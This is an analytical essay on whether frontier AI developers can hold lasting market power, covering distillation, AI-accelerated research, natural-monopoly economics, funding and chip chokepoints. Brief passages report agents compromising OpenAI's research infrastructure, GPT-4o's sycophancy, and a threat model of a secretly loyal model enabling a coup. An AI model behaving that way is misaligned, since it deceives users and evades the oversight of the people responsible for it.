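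The agencies may have evidence that they can't publish, while Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its competitors' progress look like theft. Epoch's estimate falls between the two positions, since a severalfold saving is valuable but would not close a tenfold gap. Distillation also needs little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and Epoch calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

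Effective restrictions should lengthen the lag considerably if the agencies are right, but make little difference if Lambert is right. Just over eight months after Anthropic's first accusations, Moonshot published a model 64 days behind the public frontier. This is only weak evidence for Lambert's view, because the alleged copying had continued in the meantime.

### Forbidden to enter and unable to enter

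In the 1680s, an English merchant who knew the way to India, owned a ship and could pay for a cargo still had no right to trade there. The East India Company's charter excluded other merchants by law. As long as the state upheld that right, the company could keep its monopoly for decades without improving or being better at the trade than they were.

A company can match Anthropic's best model without Anthropic's permission, but it needs money, chips, skilled people and knowledge that Anthropic keeps secret. Secrecy weakens whenever an employee leaves or a competitor works out the same method, and no court or parliament can later make people forget what they have learned. Cost becomes less of an obstacle as training gets cheaper. A developer that relies on these barriers has to keep inventing because each advantage wears away.

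The law gives secrecy some protection. A developer can sue a former employee who takes its code, and can close the accounts of customers who break its terms by distilling its models. But these rules forbid only particular ways of copying, so a follower that gets to the same result through its own research breaks none of them. The East India Company's monopoly covered the trade itself, so Sandys would have had no defence even if he had found his own route to India.

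The third premise is largely right about publicly available models. On most tests, at least one follower reaches the leaders' level within three to seven months. The lag is probably longer for work unlike any public benchmark. Only a few developers catch up this quickly, so the premise's "others" is too broad. On December 3, the best American open-weight model was about six months behind, and the best Chinese one was about three months behind.

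A developer can earn a great deal during even a short lag. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a period of 92 days, which is almost exactly the lag that Raschka measured, although only part of that money can have depended on being ahead. Suppose a new model brings its developer $500 million a month more than it would if followers had already matched it. With a lag of four months, the rent is $2 billion. If the developer also releases a better model every four months, it would earn rent continuously, even though followers catch up with every model. Goldstein and Salib are right that each such opportunity is short, but that limits a developer's income only if there are long gaps between them.

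## Whether a short lead could become permanent

A lead of about three months has helped AI developers earn money but has not stopped others from catching up. Cotra argued in June 2026 that the same lead could be worth far more once AI does much of the research behind new models. The leader would then have an advantage much like an exclusive right, even without a charter.

### Cotra's argument

Cotra starts from the premise that the leading developers are close together, and the index scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 mostly support this. Google had the top score in November 2025, OpenAI in December, and Anthropic the following June, when its Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 against 161.7 for OpenAI's best model. By mid-August Google had fallen further behind, with a best score of 157.1, a level OpenAI had passed in early March.

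AI might enormously speed up AI research. A company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers could then quickly build systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. If it sold them, the police and the army might have to rely on that one company for protection, even from the company's own AI. A model secretly loyal to the company's chief executive could betray a government that depended on it. If the company kept its best model to itself, Cotra thinks it could plausibly develop weapons that threatened the US military. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly warns that a few executives or officials could gain sole access to the most powerful systems.

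The size of a lead in capability depends on how fast progress is:

*gap = pace of progress × lead in time.*

At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a three-month lead amounts to 3.5 points, which is about the margin of error on a single model's score. If progress became ten times faster (an illustrative assumption, not a forecast), the same lead would amount to 35 points. That is the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in April 2024.

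In this example the follower never falls more than three months behind. If progress slowed to its old pace, the gap would shrink back to 3.5 points within three months. Acceleration alone therefore gives the leader a large but temporary advantage. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use that period to gain something lasting, as the East India Company did when it acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes, or the follower's delay would have to grow beyond three months.

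Self-improvement doesn't necessarily make the delay grow. If each developer's speed depended only on how good its own models were, the follower would reach each stage three months after the leader, however fast both were moving. The delay would grow if the leader had more chips, or if it hid models and methods that the follower would otherwise have learned from.

### How much AI already speeds up research

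The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

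If scores on Epoch AI's index rose twice as fast, a three-month lead would be worth 7 points. But Anthropic can speed up without its lead growing. Its best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Part of the later gain was catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 had been 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's own estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models, though this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

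In November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI agents now do a large amount of work inside OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. Hours are a weak measure of results, however. People still set the research priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

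Choosing good experiments may matter more than writing code faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments by letting a model design them and interpret the results while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one chip. The baseline was the best attempt on each of eight tasks by 24 human experts working under the same conditions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before.

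If that trend carried over to real AI research, a developer three months ahead of a rival would need half as much time as the rival on the same chips to get the same result. That would help it stay ahead, which makes this the best evidence for a compounding lead. But the quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no newly invented component in the 540 model submissions they checked, though the experts' submissions had none either. Real research is less tidy than these tasks, which had clear scores and fitted on a single chip. In a test of only four tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved when they could not see how their work would be scored.

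For acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement must speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculate that this effect is not yet strong enough but appears to be growing. In their model, each extra point on Epoch AI's index must raise effective research effort by about 17%, but they estimate the current increase at about 9%. Jaffe and Sherburn find that choosing experiments better could make up the difference, but only if AI directed every experiment and almost no research money went to people.

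### Why followers might keep up

Followers can get some of the same acceleration by buying the leading developers' coding agents. Followers also benefited from the last large increase in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI released the first such model in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 came within 3 points of OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, and Google had the top score by the end of March. The pace had more than doubled, from 6 points a year to 14, yet OpenAI did not gain a lasting lead. A method that OpenAI had kept secret might have taken longer to spread.

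Experiments also take time and chips. Suppose a project spends 60% of its time on coding and analysis and 40% waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project still takes 46% of its original time, so it goes only about 2.2 times faster. If AI also halves the time spent waiting for experiments, the project goes about 3.8 times faster. A tenfold gain would require still better experiments or many more chips, so the leader's advantage depends partly on who controls computing power.

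Estimates of this limit vary widely. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that making researchers' work about five times faster would be enough. In August, new security rules cut the chips OpenAI assigned to experiments with its Astra models by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers had more experiments to run than its chips could handle.

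The evidence for diminishing returns is mixed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But according to Globaia, METR also found that the gains came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

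### Models that nobody else can use

A follower cannot buy, test or distill a model that its developer keeps private. Automated research could also make methods easier to keep secret. Researchers who join a competitor take their knowledge with them, but an AI agent stays on its developer's computers unless someone steals it. A company whose agents made most of its discoveries might need to tell only a few employees how its best methods worked.

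Anthropic already treats such knowledge as commercially valuable. It redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Little is known about how long developers use new models internally before selling them. OpenAI was running experiments with Astra models by July 20, about six weeks before GPT-6 Astra went on sale. Those were training experiments, so the dates do not show how long OpenAI's researchers had been using a finished model.

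If the leader has a model for three months before releasing it, a follower three months behind in public could be six months behind in total. At twice the current pace on Epoch AI's index, a six-month lag would be a gap of 14 points. The gap would be smaller if the follower also had an unreleased model.

### From capability to power

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They also doubt that success on tasks with clear answers carries over to open-ended research. In their first tests of agents on such research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

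If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions adopt AI slowly, a lead of a few months would often end before it brought much power. An army that took two years to approve and adopt a new system could choose among several suppliers by the time it was ready. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would leave fewer customers dependent on the leader.

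Their view is less reassuring about a company that uses its best model itself. Such a company could use the model to find software flaws or improve its next model without waiting for hospitals or ministries to change. Weapons would take longer, because even a brilliant design needs materials, factories and tests. Cotra's argument is therefore stronger for hacking and AI research than for physical weapons, unless the lead lasts long enough to build them.

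### The proposal to open internal models

Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to let anyone buy access to any model they use internally. The developer would keep the model's parameters and the income from selling access, but competitors could use the model for their own research and governments could use it for defence. Cotra would also require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to check that companies followed both rules.

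The access rule would be hard to apply to dangerous models. Anthropic limited one of its models to vetted partners in April 2026, but under this rule it would have had to sell the model to everyone or stop using it. A regulator would also have to decide when testing a new model becomes using it, and whether offering it at a very high price counts as making it available. Even if the price were fair, a developer short of chips could reserve most of them for its own researchers. The rule would work best if it covered how much access customers can buy as well as their right to buy it.

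Cotra also considers keeping several companies at the same level, but thinks this would be difficult to arrange and could make AI itself more dangerous. In a close race, companies have less time to make sure their models are safe and remain under human control. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in July after agents compromised its research infrastructure. A company three months ahead could pause for that long and keep most of its lead, but one only ten days ahead would fall behind. The access rule has a similar problem, because it would help followers catch up.

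### Signs that a lead is compounding

The clearest sign that a lead was becoming permanent would be a follower whose delay in catching up grew over several generations of models, measured on private tests that included unreleased models. A growing gap in test scores would be weaker evidence, since faster progress widens it even when the delay stays the same. Another sign would be one developer keeping the top score for much longer than before while its rivals had similar numbers of chips.

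Comparable assessments at several developers could show whether the leader's research was speeding up more than its followers'. METR's study covers only Anthropic, so it can't show this. OpenAI has called for a law requiring developers to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. To reveal a compounding lead, developers would need to report when they began using each model internally and how much computing power they used for their own research. If a developer gave up profitable sales to run more of its own research agents, that would suggest that it expected the lead to grow.

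## Whether the cost of frontier AI limits the number of firms

Even if no developer's lead compounds, frontier AI may cost so much that only one or a few firms can afford to stay in the market. High costs could keep newcomers out even if no firm has a charter. The usual example is a railway between two towns, where a second line would cost about as much as the first and the two would share the same passengers.

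### What makes a market a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. If *C(Q)* is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, one firm is cheaper than two when

*C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).*

In a natural monopoly this is true however two firms might divide the output that the market wants. Economists call such costs subadditive.

High fixed costs alone don't make an industry a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib use the example of a ping-pong ball factory, which is expensive to build and cheap to run. If one factory can meet world demand, a second is a waste. But suppose a factory costs $10 million and can make 100 million balls a year, while demand is 200 million. Meeting that demand takes two factories whoever owns them, so two firms can do it as cheaply as one. Airlines and power plants also combine high fixed costs with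 low marginal costs (the cost of one more unit), yet they turned out not to be natural monopolies.

Unlike a factory, a trained model can be copied at almost no cost, and its developer can run the copies on as many chips as it can get. Suppose training costs $1 billion and answering all customers' questions costs $5 billion. One developer could serve everyone for $6 billion, while two developers with equally good models would need $7 billion. By the strict definition this is a natural monopoly, and it would still be one if training cost only a thousand dollars. How many firms will survive depends on whether a second developer could earn back its $1 billion, which the definition doesn't settle.

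### The case that AI is a natural monopoly

Narechania argued in a 2022 article, *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, that the firm with the most users can charge the least. Training a model takes far more computing than answering a query, so the average cost of a query keeps falling as the number of queries grows. Narechania and Sitaraman later argued that the cost of training also keeps new firms from entering the market.

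Their other argument is about network effects, which exist when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Facebook, for example, is more useful to its members when more of their friends join. With AI, the effect would come through training data. The developer of a popular model collects more conversations and uses them to improve the model, which attracts more users. Narechania adds that the first developer in a market gets recent and relevant data from customers before any competitor can.

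Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, reached a similar conclusion about the most capable models. They were partly answering a leaked memo in which a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had significant barriers against competitors. They pointed to the scarcity of talent, data and computing power, and to economies of scope, meaning that one company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can. Large technology companies had invested in most of the leading developers, and a developer might extend its power into the products that other firms built on its model. Vipra and Korinek thought the market might end up with one or a few leading producers, which regulators might have to treat like public utilities. They expected intense competition among producers of less capable models.

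### Market size and running costs

Goldstein and Salib reply that training is cheap relative to the size of the market. They speculate that GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion to train, and they put the cost of running ChatGPT for its 900 million users at around $5 billion. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. They argue that fixed costs do not shut competitors out if $6 billion of costs can bring in more than $10 billion. The running costs also make AI look less like ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer.

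This calculation leaves out most of what OpenAI spent. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company spent $34 billion in 2025. Goldstein and Salib accept that frontier developers lose money, but attribute the losses mostly to research and growth rather than to past investments that failed. That is a fair account of the losses, but if a developer must keep paying for research to stay at the frontier, the research is part of the cost of competing there.

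Sales figures suggest that the cost of frontier AI must limit the number of firms. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), a reading of the company's prospectus, finds that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Unlike a railway company, which can run trains on the same track for decades, an AI developer that stopped training would soon be left with models that few of today's customers choose.

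Anthropic's accounts also give some idea of how costs change with volume. Its compute and infrastructure expense rose less than fourfold, from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue rose about fourteenfold, from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion. If most of the computing had gone to serving customers, the two should have grown at closer rates. The difference suggests a large fixed cost, which Narechania's argument depends on, although models becoming cheaper to run would have had a similar effect.

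Narechania conceded in 2022 that the fixed cost of developing software was small compared with the cost of a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicating it would waste little. That is no longer true of frontier AI. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Much of that computing will serve customers, but a company has to be very sure of its future sales before it commits to spending that much.

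These costs apply only at the frontier, since followers can reproduce slightly older capabilities for much less. Goldstein and Salib add that new technology often ends natural monopolies. Their example is the American railways, which had a large cost advantage in the late nineteenth century and lost much of it after trucks arrived in the 1920s. But that took several decades, during which railway companies could make a lot of money and gain political influence.

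### User data and product differences

Goldstein and Salib's answer on network effects is more convincing. They argue that because developers now rely mainly on reinforcement learning with tasks that engineers have prepared, user data is, "to a first approximation, irrelevant", and that too much of it can even do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Goldstein and Salib see this as a result of training too heavily on users' preferences.

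User data could become important again. To learn an electrician's work, a model might have to watch by video and direct a person's hands, and records of those sessions would be valuable. But it is unclear whether the electrician would be a customer or someone the developer paid to teach the model. If the developer paid the electrician, any other developer with enough money could pay electricians to do the same.

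Reinforcement learning weakens one argument for natural monopoly, because a developer without many users can now catch up more easily, though only if it has the money. It strengthens another argument, because practice tasks are expensive to build and cost a developer the same whether it has a thousand customers or a billion.

Network effects don't always produce a monopoly. TikTok and Pinterest grew despite Facebook's enormous membership, and MySpace quickly lost its users once Facebook competed with it. These effects are weakest when people can easily use several products at once. About half of the American businesses that buy AI already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic.

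Customers may also want different things from a model. Some people prefer the way Claude writes, and a model that is better at code may be worse at mathematics. Goldstein and Salib expect many buyers to keep paying for more than one model even if one of them is cheaper or better on average. Vipra and Korinek's point about economies of scope partly answers this, since a single company could sell several models with different strengths. But it would have to guess which differences customers wanted, and experts disagree deeply about how to improve AI. Several companies trying different approaches are more likely than one to find out what works.

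Goldstein and Salib agree that developers are competing for scarce researchers. This scarcity raises every developer's costs, but it doesn't give one firm a monopoly as long as researchers can change employers. Goldstein and Salib say little about the links between developers and cloud companies.

### Why a larger market may not bring more firms

The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) offers a way to estimate how many firms a market can support. A sunk cost is spending that a firm must make to enter a market and cannot recover if it leaves. An AI developer that leaves can resell its chips, but it cannot recover what it spent on wages and electricity for an outdated model.

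Sutton's simplest model has *N* identical firms selling the same product, each deciding how much to supply. Buyers spend a fixed total, *R*, whatever the price. Under these assumptions the gap between price and running cost is 1/*N* of the price, so it is 50% with two firms and 10% with ten. Each firm has revenue of *R/N* and keeps 1/*N* of it, which leaves *R/N²* to pay for entry. If entry costs *F*, firms keep entering until

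*R/N² = F, so N = √(R/F).*

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of the AI market. Revenue and entry cost must cover the same period. The number of firms is rounded down because a firm that could not recover its costs would stay out.

| Market revenue | Entry cost per firm | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 10 |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 3 |
| $400 billion | $1 billion | 20 |
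| $400 billion | $10 billion | 6 |
| $400 billion | $40 billion | 3 |

With ten firms in the $100 billion market, each sells $10 billion of the product and keeps 10% of that, which just covers an entry cost of $1 billion. If entry costs $10 billion, the market supports only three firms, which each keep about $11 billion. A fourth would cut this to about $6 billion each, too little to cover the cost of entry.

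When the entry cost is fixed, a market four times as large supports twice as many firms. But Sutton pointed out that firms often choose how much to sink into advertising or research, for example. A better product earns more revenue in a larger market, so each firm has a reason to spend more and its rivals have to follow. If entry costs grow as fast as the market, there is still room for only three firms, as the last row of the table shows. Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. He found that larger markets could be much less concentrated when firms advertised little, but that the leading firms kept substantial shares even in large markets when advertising was heavy.

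Spending at the AI frontier has followed the same pattern. Goldstein and Salib cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the computing cost of training the largest models was doubling every eight months. Starting from GPT-4's $100 million in March 2023, that pace gives about $1.2 billion by August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Outsiders guessed $1 billion. The cost of any given capability was falling at about the same rate, but the leading firms spent the savings, and more, on better models.

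Price competition also affects how many firms can survive. If two ping-pong factories cut their prices until sales covered only their running costs, neither would recover the cost of building the factory. A firm that foresaw this would never build the second one. The price cuts of 2026 are good for customers, but if margins fell far enough, some developers could no longer pay for their next model.

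The cost of frontier AI is a problem for the future that Goldstein and Salib sketch. They imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI developers each have $10 trillion of revenue and keep 1% of it as profit. They also say that prices would cover little more than the cost of running the models. If so, each company's $100 billion profit would also have to pay for its training and research. If staying at the frontier cost more than that, prices would have to rise or a company would have to leave.

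Sutton's formula gives a rough estimate of how many firms the present market can support. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. If staying at the frontier costs $6.75 billion a year, the formula gives four firms. At $12 billion it gives three, and at $27 billion it gives two. The true cost is uncertain because the companies' total spending includes the cost of serving customers, but OpenAI's total spending of $34 billion in 2025 makes $1 billion look far too low. The estimate also treats all products as identical and leaves out other developers' revenue. Differences between products would leave room for more firms, while tougher price competition would leave room for fewer.

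### The money developers raised in 2026

A high entry cost excludes only firms that can't raise the money, and in 2026 a few companies raised enormous sums. Goldstein and Salib list Anthropic's February round, and *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026) gives the next round for each of the two leading developers. The figures for the share sales come from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) and *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan.

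| Company | Month in 2026 | Amount | Company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| OpenAI | March | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic | May | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI | June | $75 billion | $1.77 trillion |
| Anthropic | November | $81.3 billion from the public and $26 billion privately | $1.5 trillion |

Not all of this pays for AI. SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares in its public offering and keep the proceeds.

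Anthropic's reported losses overstate how unprofitable frontier AI has been. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, three times the company's revenue. But as Nolan explains, most of the loss in the first half was an accounting charge, which arose because Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the notes rose in value with the company. Its operating loss for those six months was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

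*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter. By the end of June it held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. But it has promised to buy so much computing that its revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the cost. This is possible, since revenue was still growing by about 45% a quarter in the summer, but the commitments will be hard to reverse if growth slows.

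OpenAI shows how quickly investors can become less willing to pay. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The report attributed the lack of growth largely to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. In September OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected. By December 2 it had raised about $11 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

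The company's difficulties fit Sutton's account, in which a firm that falls behind on quality loses the revenue it needs to catch up. But a company valued at more than $1 trillion still has options, and an $11 billion round would have been extraordinary a few years earlier.

The largest technology companies depend less on funding rounds because they have other businesses. West (2026) told the Senate banking committee in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026. Google also announced a plan to raise $80 billion for AI, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave as one reason Anthropic's lead could be fleeting. The cost of frontier AI therefore excludes most firms but, unlike a charter, does not exclude those most able to challenge the leaders.

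### What a crash could do

There may be more developers today than the market can support, because investors are funding them in the expectation of later profits. If that funding stopped, some developers could fail or have to sell their businesses. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, many American railways went bankrupt, and bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined them into a few large groups.

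A crash in AI could work in much the same way. A developer that relies on outside money would have to cut its research first, and its models would fall behind. A company with plenty of cash could then buy its chips, its customer contracts or the whole business. Competition authorities might be reluctant to object, since American merger policy can allow a rival to buy a failing company if nobody else will. The state supported the merger of London's two East India companies in 1709, but after an AI crash, governments might only need to accept that the alternative to a merger was bankruptcy.

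The largest firms' ability to buy others depends on how badly the crash hurt them. West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. Those that borrowed the rest might be short of money at the same time as their acquisition targets. Anthropic's large commitments could likewise turn it from a buyer into a seller.

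A crash could also make entry cheaper. Chips would fall in price and experienced researchers would be looking for work, as happened with equipment and staff after earlier booms. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* questions whether the benefits would spread as widely this time, because the conditions that helped in past cycles are missing. It suggests that open-weight models could remain useful after their developers stop investing, since others can keep using them. These models would help firms that build products more than firms that want to train the next frontier model. Chips also lose value much faster than railway lines, so a newcomer would have only a few years to benefit from cheap ones.

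Wheeler's argument is therefore plausible for the frontier if at least one large firm survives the crash with spare cash. It is weaker for older capabilities, because a buyer cannot take back models that people have already downloaded.

### Market power as a reward for innovation

Goldstein and Salib think some market power in AI might be good. They rely on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for their work on growth through creative destruction, in which new products displace old ones. An inventor needs to expect some profit before competitors catch up. If a model costs $3 billion and competitors match it after four months, the developer must earn an extra $750 million a month to recover the cost. If they match it after two months, the developer needs an extra $1.5 billion a month and may decide not to build the model.

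Adam Smith defended temporary trading monopolies on similar grounds. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI may already be close to the best balance. About four frontier developers can earn high profits for a while, until followers compete those profits away, which gives the leaders a reason to innovate again. Goldstein and Salib conclude that even if AI were a natural monopoly, doing nothing might be the best response for now. They particularly oppose utility regulation, which would have a government choose the direction of a technology that nobody can forecast well.

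The economics supports a weaker claim. Goldstein and Salib credit the idea of a "sweet spot" between too much and too little competition to Aghion and Howitt's original model, but in that model more market power leads to more research. The idea comes mainly from a 2005 paper that Aghion and Howitt wrote with Nick Bloom, Richard Blundell and Rachel Griffith, using data on British firms. They found that competition encourages innovation when firms are closely matched, because each wants to escape its rivals, but can discourage firms that are far behind. This fits the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic quite well, but it gives no reason to think that four developers are better than three or eight.

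The number of firms may affect safety as well as the pace of innovation. Vipra and Korinek warn that competition may push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. A more concentrated market could ease that pressure, but widespread reliance on one model would spread its faults through the whole economy. A calculation of how much profit an inventor needs leaves out both effects.

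Market power has no fixed end date, unlike a patent, which expires whether or not the invention has paid for itself. Firms can also use temporary profits to pay for lasting advantages. The argument for leaving rents alone therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that they keep disappearing.

### One firm, a few or many

The cost of frontier AI is likely to limit the frontier to a few firms. A single firm is unlikely, unless a crash or a merger removes the others, because customers have different needs and several giant companies can afford to compete. Many firms are also unlikely, because the leaders spend more as the market grows and newcomers have to match them. Behind the frontier, costs fall quickly, so many more firms can compete.

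The high cost of frontier AI gives the leading developers some of the protection that a charter gave the East India Company, but they still face possible competition from any company that can raise tens of billions of dollars.

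## Whether control of computing power replaces the charter

A company that has raised tens of billions of dollars for frontier AI still has to obtain compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, most of which are in data centres. Few firms make these chips and few own the data centres, so both are chokepoints, stages of supply that many firms depend on and few control. Goldstein and Salib left chips and cloud computing out of their case for competition, so the objection's fourth premise, that nothing keeps rivals out of AI the way a charter kept them out of trade, is still open.

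### From lithography machines to AI chips

Making a chip starts with lithography, in which a machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines. ASML spent about two decades turning early research into machines that factories could rely on, and in 2012 three of its largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, helped pay for the work. The nearest substitute is an older kind of machine, which both ASML and Nikon make, that uses light of a much longer wavelength. Chipmakers can get fairly fine patterns from it by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure costs money and spoils more chips.

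Most companies that design AI chips own no factory and hire a foundry to manufacture their designs. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives Taiwan's TSMC 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter, Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. Those shares put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 5,300, almost three times the level at which US officials call a market highly concentrated. The shares cover all kinds of chips, including simple ones that many foundries can make, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the most advanced chips. AI orders kept TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre production lines fully booked.

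A leading foundry is slow to copy because a factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, and the owner then has to raise the yield, the proportion of working chips on each wafer. Intel and Samsung are the nearest substitutes for TSMC. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both had chips of the newest, 2-nanometre generation on the market in the first quarter, before TSMC did. But these were their own chips for laptops and phones, and Counterpoint Research reports that Samsung was still working mainly on its yield. Neither launch shows that Intel or Samsung could make large AI chips in the volumes that outside customers need.

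AI chips also need memory close by to supply them with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked layers of DRAM, a computer's working memory, placed next to the processor. Only three firms make it in quantity. Counterpoint put their market shares in the second quarter at 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. The broker Bernstein estimates from regional export statistics that Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, with sales of $8.7 billion to SK hynix's $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

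Firms already in the HBM market can therefore overtake each other quickly, but entering it is much harder. Even SK hynix had trouble with data signals in HBM4, its newest product, which delayed customers' approval and postponed full production to the third quarter. The most likely newcomer is China's CXMT. Its share of the wider DRAM market rose from 5% to 9% in a year, according to 第一财经's *机构：新一代HBM价格将持续上涨 存储供应商四季度营收有望创新纪录* (2026). Counterpoint expects that share to come under pressure as the three leaders ship more HBM4.

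Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and TSMC makes them. Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute was at most 79% at the end of 2025, because Google and Amazon also design AI chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google has around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it on its own chips, called TPUs. TPUs therefore made up about 19% of the world total, and Amazon's Trainium chips at one campus in Indiana made up another 2.5%. The other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia, so its actual share was probably well over half.

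Nvidia is hard to displace partly because engineers have spent nearly twenty years writing software for its chips. A rival with an equally good design would also need space on TSMC's production lines and a supply of high-bandwidth memory. The nearest substitutes are Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and chips from AMD, another American designer.

### Who owns the data centres and who rents them

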